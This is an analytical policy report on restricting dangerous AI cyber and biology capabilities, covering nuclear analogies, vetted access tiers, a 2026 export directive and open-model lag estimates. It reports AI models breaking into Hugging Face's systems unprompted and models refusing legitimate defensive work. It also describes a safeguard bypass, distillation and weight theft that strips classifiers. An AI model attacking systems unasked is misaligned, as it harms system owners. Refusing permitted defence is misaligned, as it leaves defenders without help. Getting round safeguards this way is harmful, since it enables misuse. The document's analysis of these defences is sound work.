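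Hendrycks and colleagues reply that computing power largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing that went into a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that larger training runs have produced better models. But it doesn't show how much computing the same performance will need three years later, which matters more for keeping a capability from terrorists.

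A more basic difference between chips and uranium is that every bomb needs its own fissile material, while a model needs an enormous cluster of chips only once, for training, and a finished copy runs on far fewer. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the material. Chips are a much weaker bottleneck for someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights than for someone training a frontier model. Toner likewise argues that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but can realistically limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Eight chips are enough to answer one person's questions about biology, but not to run thousands of copies of a large model at once, which a big campaign of cyberattacks might need.

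Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls give the controlling country time before its competitors catch up. Their argument therefore counts against trying to deny access permanently, but not against delaying it.

The number of capable actors follows a similar pattern. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, so AI development is far more spread out than bomb-making ever was. But only a few companies can train a frontier model, and a new capability may start with one of them. Restricting it can therefore be fairly simple at first, as it was for Breit, who had to deal with only a few journal editors. It gets harder quickly, because many models a generation behind the best are free to download.

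### Civil and military use

Klyman and Piliero give the most weight to the separation between peaceful and military work. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries that are meant to maintain that separation. AI models lack it, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a poison.

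Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. Some countries extract plutonium for civilian fuel, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The Acheson committee wanted such plants under international ownership for this reason. Still, inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, and no comparable measurement exists for an AI model. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that AI fits poorly with treaties on capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, because the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and what decisions people let it influence.

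That suggests restricting access by user and by request, which a developer can do as long as it hosts the model. The Atomic Energy Commission's access permits worked in much the same way. The approach suits biology better than cybersecurity, because few people have a legitimate need for help with dangerous viruses, while people who repair software and people who attack it both start by looking for flaws. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or what they ask it to do.

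Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI is much more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry, so restricting it would mean giving up more. This is a strong objection to controlling AI as a whole, and a fairly strong one to controlling chips, which all those industries need. It is a much weaker objection to withholding advanced virology capabilities from unverified customers, because most of them would never notice the restriction.

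### Copies and custody

Soviet scientists needed four years to build a bomb even with Fuchs's description of one. Someone who obtains an AI model's weights already has the finished product and doesn't need to repeat the training, so the tacit knowledge that made bombs hard to copy matters much less for AI. Running and adapting the model takes some engineering skill, but many people have it.

AI models are also easier to transfer secretly than nuclear technology, because their weights can be sent over the internet. Klyman and Piliero point out that other countries are likely to notice when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross a border. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than those on physical goods.

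War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* contrasts governments, which guard nuclear weapons with soldiers and protect them against unauthorised use, with AI companies, whose business depends on spreading their product quickly and widely. The contrast is slightly overdrawn, since a company can sell access to a model to millions of people without giving any of them a copy. But guarding the model's weights only prevents copying, and the intruders in Anthropic's September 2026 report did their damage with ordinary hosted models. Nuclear custody carries no equivalent risk, because governments do not sell the use of their warheads.

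### A threshold that gets cheaper

The most damaging objection to the analogy is about cost. Toner distinguishes two things a policy might try to control. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models can do at a given time. Training those models keeps getting more expensive, so the developers to watch remain few and their computing clusters are huge. A *fixed-capability target* is one particular ability, such as helping someone engineer smallpox in a garage. That ability may be extremely expensive when a model first has it, but the cost of reproducing it then falls.

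Terrorist misuse is a problem of the second kind, because a group needs only a model that is good enough, whether or not a better one exists. Toner illustrates this by imagining a world in which a bomb takes less and less uranium to build.

Kemp argued that centrifuges brought enrichment within reach of small engineering teams. Fissile material therefore became easier to make, although a bomb still needed about as much of it as before. But the change took decades, and a would-be bomb-maker still had to find uranium and hide a plant.

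Hendrycks and colleagues justify tracking chips mainly as a way to stop terrorists, but Toner's distinction shows that this control weakens fastest against terrorists and would work for longer against states and companies trying to train frontier models. Toner likes several of their measures for that second purpose, and thinks that chips that report their location might one day help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Her objection applies less to the other two parts of the proposal, guarding weights and screening users, because they do not depend on chips being scarce. They do depend on every developer with the capability taking part, and the number of such developers keeps growing as costs fall.

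Some people reply to Toner that only the frontier matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. She accepts that this may work in some cases, but sees it as one way to use an adaptation buffer, not as a reason to aim for indefinite denial. Defenders would still have to get the newer model and start using it before the attacks came.

The nuclear threshold was also easier to recognise. Horowitz and Kahn note that a state either has the bomb or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. The first Soviet test left fallout, but according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, no equivalent signal is likely when a rival first develops an AI that surpasses people at everything. The article adds that even in 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe the evidence until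 they saw more. Less extreme capabilities are easier to detect once a model is public, because anyone can test it. But a rival could also have a stolen copy or a secret government model, and a developer could go on restricting a capability without knowing that the rival already had it.

### Owners and enemies

The scientists of the Manhattan Project worked for the state, which decided what to release. Private companies develop most frontier AI, and their executives largely decide when to release it. An article in War on the Rocks compares these executives with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone but is elected and can be impeached. Daalder finds it absurd that governments forbid companies to own nuclear weapons yet let them own a technology that one AI chief executive compares to weapons material.

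Governments can still restrict a private AI model abruptly, though this gives them less control than owning it would. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos-class models. The order amounted in practice to a blanket ban because it was so hard to separate Americans from foreigners quickly, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. The Commerce Department later let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos* explains why export law was an awkward fit. The law has long covered software, but lawmakers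 built it around discrete transfers, and a hosted model gives its users continuing access without transferring the model itself.

A shared enemy may be the hardest condition to reproduce. American physicists accepted censorship in 1940 because Germany was winning the war. AI developers compete mainly with one another. Hatz finds that scholars often mention that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues propose terrorists as the common enemy, and the Nunn–Lugar programme shows that former rivals can cooperate against such a threat.

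The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is supposed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, is a less encouraging precedent. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share some idea of what stability would mean. American pressure also helped the treaty. According to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including threats to end military support. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

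A superpower could put similar pressure on smaller countries over AI, but it would have to restrain its own developers first. According to the Modern War Institute, the Trump administration has instead supported open-weight models, largely so that the world adopts American AI before Chinese AI. The nuclear institutions have not taken up the task either. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the treaty's 2026 review conference removed every mention of AI from the draft and still failed to agree on a final document.

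| Feature of the nuclear case | Nearest equivalent in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input for making the first weapon | Very large chip clusters for training a frontier model | Yes, while the supply of chips stays concentrated |
| Scarce input for every further weapon | A small number of chips for running a copy | Hardly |
| Few capable actors | A few companies at the frontier, many more just behind | In part, and only at first |
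| A line between civil and military use | Limits on users and requests, set by the developer | In part, while the developer hosts the model |
| Costly copying | Weights that anyone who has them can duplicate | No |
| A fixed threshold | A dangerous ability that gets cheaper to reproduce | No |
| State ownership | Private ownership, with occasional government orders | In part |
| A shared enemy | Terrorist groups, but no agreement on what to give up to stop them | In part |

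## How do staged access programmes for AI work, and who decides?

A developer that hosts its own model can decide who uses it and what they may ask it to do. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used this control to set up formal programmes, mostly for cybersecurity, with smaller ones for biology. Until June the two companies made nearly all the decisions themselves, including whether a model was dangerous and when to let more people use it. The US government then began to make some of these decisions, at first with almost no warning.

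### Testing for danger

OpenAI sets its danger thresholds in advance, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out its next model, Astra, reaching this level.

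OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a standard test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. When experts set Astra to work on a hardened web browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

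OpenAI's policy allows the company to release a model rated Critical if it first puts stronger safeguards in place. The company judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards changed quickly. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made much the same point on 2 June. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of that class, to the public and described its new safeguards as robust enough. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting round the safeguards for a wide range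 of harmful requests, though the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, but outsiders could not have predicted the release from what the company had published seven days earlier.

### One model, two levels of access

Project Glasswing, which began in April, was the simplest kind of tier. Anthropic chose the members, and nobody else could use Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it looked for those whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect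 more than 100 million people.

With Fable 5, Anthropic began to restrict parts of a model instead of the whole. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check users' requests and Fable's answers. An older, weaker model answers requests that look like risky cybersecurity work and requests in most areas of biology and chemistry, and the user is told. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train another model to imitate Fable, a practice called *distillation*. In Anthropic's early data, the switch to the older model affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5, released the same day to Glasswing members, was the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions.

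This arrangement lets a developer allow access to one field at a time. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology restrictions but with the cybersecurity ones still in place. A developer can also allow one task at a time. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next public version could look for flaws in software but not write code to exploit them, and its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted programmers about 60 per cent less often.

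By May 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber had three levels, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates with an example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a working demonstration of a published flaw. For a verified defender, it would write the demonstration but not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, would do both. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable.

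In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, partly because defenders kept getting refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, so its users may get more capability as well as fewer refusals.

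### Getting in

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced Glasswing's selected membership with a system that security teams can apply to, and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier. The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations give their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
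- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Up to 75 people in an organisation can have access. The target for a decision is two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower.
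- **Specialized Access** allows authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. An organisation must show that it may test such systems and explain what it cannot do in the tier below. The limit is 25 people, and Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

Applicants have to show more need for more dangerous material, as they did for the nuclear access permits of the 1950s. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, but it asks organisations to attest that they have security measures such as background checks on staff.

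Anthropic may still refuse an honest applicant. According to an earlier version of the rules, which Anthropic published in October, it considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risk that someone could divert the organisation's access or compel it to hand that access over. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria make sense if the aim is to keep capabilities from foreign states, but they are hard for an applicant to check or contest.

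### Conditions, monitoring and removal

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security company that wants to use the model for customers needs separate permission for each service, and the customers may receive only finished work, such as a list of repairs. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and does not allow users to build it into products for others.

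Both companies also try to stop attackers from using approved accounts. They require, or are phasing in, login methods that resist phishing. In Defense Access, Anthropic limits the digital keys that let software use the model to seven days, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. It will stop allowing these keys there from 15 December. No tier permits extortion, election interference or mass destruction of data.

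Anthropic keeps records of what people do with Mythos-class models, for 30 days by default, so that it can look for misuse. This includes business customers, some of whom were upset, and the company is introducing a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud. Automated checks still run, but by default the customer carries out any human review. This protects the customer's secrets well but would be less useful for catching misuse by the customer. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and looks for patterns of misuse across separate conversations.

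Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In the two upper tiers, an organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer console automatically loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

### Access to biology models

The biology programmes are newer, and their entry rules are less detailed. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers only to approved users. In May OpenAI opened it to selected American and allied government bodies working on public health and biodefence. It also began sponsoring access for vetted developers who build tools such as ones that detect outbreaks early. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations,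 which funds vaccine research, was using the model in its work on an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives professional researchers access to Mythos for research and development. The public version of Fable passes life sciences questions to weaker models, though Anthropic has made this much less likely for elementary questions about biology and medicine.

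Managed access of this kind covers general models better than it covers specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict a protein's shape, because many of those tools are already open source. Anthropic's scientists gave Mythos 5.1 freely available tools for designing and folding proteins. Across 12 targets, about half of its designs worked, compared with a typical success rate of 10 to 15 per cent. Restricting access to Mythos can therefore withhold its skill in choosing and combining such tools, but the tools themselves remain freely available.

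| Programme | Who qualifies | Who checks | What other users do not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | About 50 organisations with critical software, later about 200 | Anthropic, increasingly with the US government | Mythos Preview; from June, the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations that do security work | Anthropic | Reliable help with tasks such as malware analysis |
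| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations with proven testing teams | Anthropic | Help with developing attacks for authorised tests |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Anthropic and the US government | Help with the highest-risk tests |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Professional life scientists | Anthropic, with the US government | Mythos's help with biological research |
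| Daybreak Blue | Verified defenders | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved security researchers and testers | OpenAI | Specialised cyber models |
| Astra's advanced cyber uses, at launch | A small group of testers, including the US government | OpenAI | Advanced cyber work with Astra |
| GPT-Rosalind | Selected public bodies and sponsored developers | OpenAI | The model |

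### The government steps in

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI before release. He had postponed an earlier version in May, hours before the planned signing. The June order set up a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, but described developers' participation as voluntary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

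Ten days later the government used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic received the export control directive that barred foreign nationals three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it took both models offline for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and adds that the government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

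The concern turned out to stem from a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

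Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and reached a similar conclusion, finding no risk beyond those that other public models already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the directive had a factual basis, and he called the directive a very foolish policy for a government that wanted to beat China. Stamos works for an AI security company, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their explanation is specific and other researchers could check it.

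An official could fairly argue for a short pause on the grounds that nobody could know on that Friday how serious the weakness was, and that two weeks offline was reasonable while they found out. That argument does not explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same trick. The order also shut out the foreign companies and agencies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software, which had no need to get round safeguards that Anthropic had already lifted for them.

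### How the models came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos returned first despite having fewer safeguards. This order is understandable because a few known American organisations were to use Mythos, whereas Fable's safety with the general public depended on the safeguards that the government doubted.

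On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI agreed to this at the government's request, although it had judged that Sol did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest model, without any law or oversight (statement quoted in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

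The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Even so, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the officials, particularly regarding foreign nationals.

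In early August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework provides for pre-release tests of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and that the government was still discussing the next steps.

By late 2026 the public could again use the leading models with safeguards. Vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak listed Astra for general use, but did not name it among the models in Daybreak Blue that refuse fewer requests. Testing before release was still officially voluntary, but in practice the government had influence. It helped review applicants to Anthropic's highest tier and had shown that it could take a model offline in an afternoon. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, but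 wants Congress to define it through a transparent process with clear technical standards. The company argues that if every finding like Amazon's justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

### The people left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. A small hospital was unlikely to be among them, although it may be easier to attack than a large software company.

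Anthropic replies that such organisations can benefit without using the model directly. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it explains that most of the danger comes from letting people instruct a model freely. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside a scanning service that returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and began working with security companies to build the model into their products. It also set aside $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software. This approach suits hospitals that mostly run other companies' software, since they need repairs and warnings more than a model to question. But hospitals still have to buy the product and get the repairs installed.

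Finished products are less useful to independent researchers, who often ask questions that no product was built to answer. These researchers can now apply for Defense Access, which is an improvement on Glasswing, but they cannot get Red Team Access as individuals, however good their record.

Foreign defenders have had the least predictable access. Glasswing's June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. Ten days after the expansion, the directive cut off everyone. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, it could offer the model only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to include others. A flaw that a European company fails to find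 in its software may also endanger its American users.

Excluding defenders from these programmes can do the most harm in an emergency. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, apparently because the work too closely resembled an attack. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. Even a two-day review would have been too slow. Defenders who expect to need help therefore have to apply for access in advance, and small organisations are the least likely to do so.

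### Can an attacker pass the vetting?

Attackers have good reasons to try to get into vetted programmes. Anthropic has found distillation campaigns that used thousands of fake accounts, and state-linked researchers have evaded its controls to get help with biology. Those cases are mostly evidence that ordinary sign-up checks are weak, and they don't show how often someone gets through the stricter checks that vetted programmes use.

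A fake company would struggle to produce the accreditations and record of past work needed for Red Team Access. Defense Access is easier to get but permits less. A genuine security firm with a dishonest employee or an intruder in its network is harder to screen out, because the firm's documents are in order. Background checks, limits on users and short-lived keys reduce that risk. Monitoring may catch some of the remaining misuse, but a developer usually sees only the request and not the contract that makes a test lawful, so it may be unable to distinguish an authorised request from an identical one made without the owner's permission.

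Vetting can make misuse slower and easier to trace, but it cannot guarantee that everyone with access is honest. It is still useful against a terrorist group with few specialists and no business history, but a foreign intelligence service could set up a convincing company or recruit someone in a real one.

### Choosing winners

Access to a restricted model is also a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security companies were rushing to add such models to their products. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and compete with firms that had to wait. The developers profit too. OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so a programme that restricts its model to approved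 customers helps it find buyers.

A developer that wants to fix widely used software quickly has good reason to start with the largest suppliers, which are bound to be rich companies. Anthropic's published tiers are fairer than private selection, because a rival can at least see what it has to prove. But the same company still writes the rules, judges the applications and sells the service. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work.

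When the government selects who gets access, political motives replace commercial ones. The administration approved Sol's first customers, but OpenAI did not name them, so outsiders could not judge whether the choice reflected security needs. Trahan's objection is strongest against this kind of selection. A published statute with fixed criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of it, whichever agency did the checking, but would probably slow urgent decisions.

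### What theft would undo

All these tiers work only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. Much of the difference between Fable and Mythos lies in the classifiers. Someone who stole the weights behind the public version could run the model without them, which would bypass the application process and give the thief something close to Mythos.

A developer that releases the guarded version to millions of people while restricting the other therefore relies on the security of the same file of weights for both. Wide use may make that file harder to protect, because serving so many customers takes many machines, and Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Keeping a model unreleased does not remove the risk of theft, because its weights exist once it has been trained.

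OpenAI has tightened its protection of Astra by encrypting saved copies of the model and isolating the systems used to develop and run it. It had good reason to do so, because in the Hugging Face incident its own models carried out an attack that it did not learn of until a week later. Nobody stole any weights in that incident, and OpenAI has since added monitoring, but the delay suggests that it might also be slow to notice a careful thief.

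A rival can get round the access tiers without theft through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. It can then release its model without safeguards. The classifiers should make Fable's answers less useful for copying its most dangerous skills, but a rival could still use those answers to build a strong general model.

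## How long does a restricted AI capability stay restricted?

Even if nobody steals or imitates a restricted model, other developers keep improving their own, and the restriction ends when one of them publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Published estimates of how long this takes range from three to about ten months. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

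### Dating an open model

To measure the lag, researchers give the same tests to open-weight models and to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They then look up when a closed model first reached the best open model's score. The research group Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores about 152. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 that November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

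A single comparison depends a lot on when companies release their models, so Epoch repeats it for every day in a period and averages the results. The average lag for January to May 2026 was four months, under a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch resampled its test results many times and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. An open model that is probably worse can therefore still count as having caught up. If the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

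The gap in points fits the longer estimate better. The best open models were on average 8 points behind, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months, with an interval of six to a little over nine months. The conversion is rough because the top score rises in jumps as new models are released.

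In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. They may have fallen slightly further behind since then, but the evidence for a trend is weak, because the difference between three months and four is smaller than the difference between the results of two ways of analysing the same 2026 data.

### The lag in cyber skills

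A general index combines mathematics, programming and many other skills, while staged access usually concerns one dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cyber skills separately since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, estimates that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months. The institute's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

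The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally need more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

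AISI considers the short tasks better evidence because it has many more of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The seven-month figure is more relevant for an attacker who wants the model to run the whole operation, since the reason it stalls makes no difference to them. If the attacker can organise the work and needs help only with the hard parts, the four-month figure is more relevant.

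The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which again suggests a lag of four months. It finds the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a lag of six months. On this evidence, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in a dangerous skill than it was overall.

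Estimates disagree on how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lags behind the American frontier in cyber skills. CAISI put the lag at about four months on its combined cyber tests, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch's index and put it at six to seven months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Four months earlier was April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but six or seven months earlier was January or February, before anyone outside Anthropic had used it. The two estimates therefore seem to differ on whether GLM-5.3's overall cyber skills match those of Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted.

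| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
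| CAISI, in Kumari | September 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the true lag is probably longer

Across 17 tests in 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train for public tests, either on purpose or because the questions end up in their training data, but they cannot easily do this with private tests.

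CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern, with a wider gap on a private test than on a public one. On a well-known public test of fixing software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private test that CAISI wrote, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 42 and 61. Companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which could make such a gap look larger than it is. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it checked its set-up by reproducing some of the scores Z.ai published.

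Easy tests also make models look closer in ability than they are. In CAISI's results for graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Mythos Preview 93, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both closed models, looked similar at first because they had nearly perfect scores on the cyber tests then in use. Harder tests later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning flaws into working attacks.

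Unreleased models also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. The lag is normally measured from when a company releases or announces a closed model, but the company may have trained the model, and so had the capability, weeks or months earlier. Epoch's index also leaves out any model without enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. The models most relevant to staged access are therefore the most likely to be missing from the comparison.

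All these estimates also measure the age of the abilities that open models have now, whereas a developer deciding whether to restrict a new model wants to know how long others will take to match it. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If a new model depends on an unusual advance, the next lag could be longer than the last, or shorter if the advance is easy to copy once people know about it.

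However, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after it announced Mythos Preview, so anyone able to get past Fable's safeguards had to wait only two months for the restricted capabilities.

### No figure for biology

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. AISI says its cyber results cannot be used to infer anything about other abilities. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI was measuring willingness to answer and did not check whether the answers were right. The safety organisation SaferAI has tested GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Estimating the lag would require dated scores on the same biology tests for a series of open and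 closed models.

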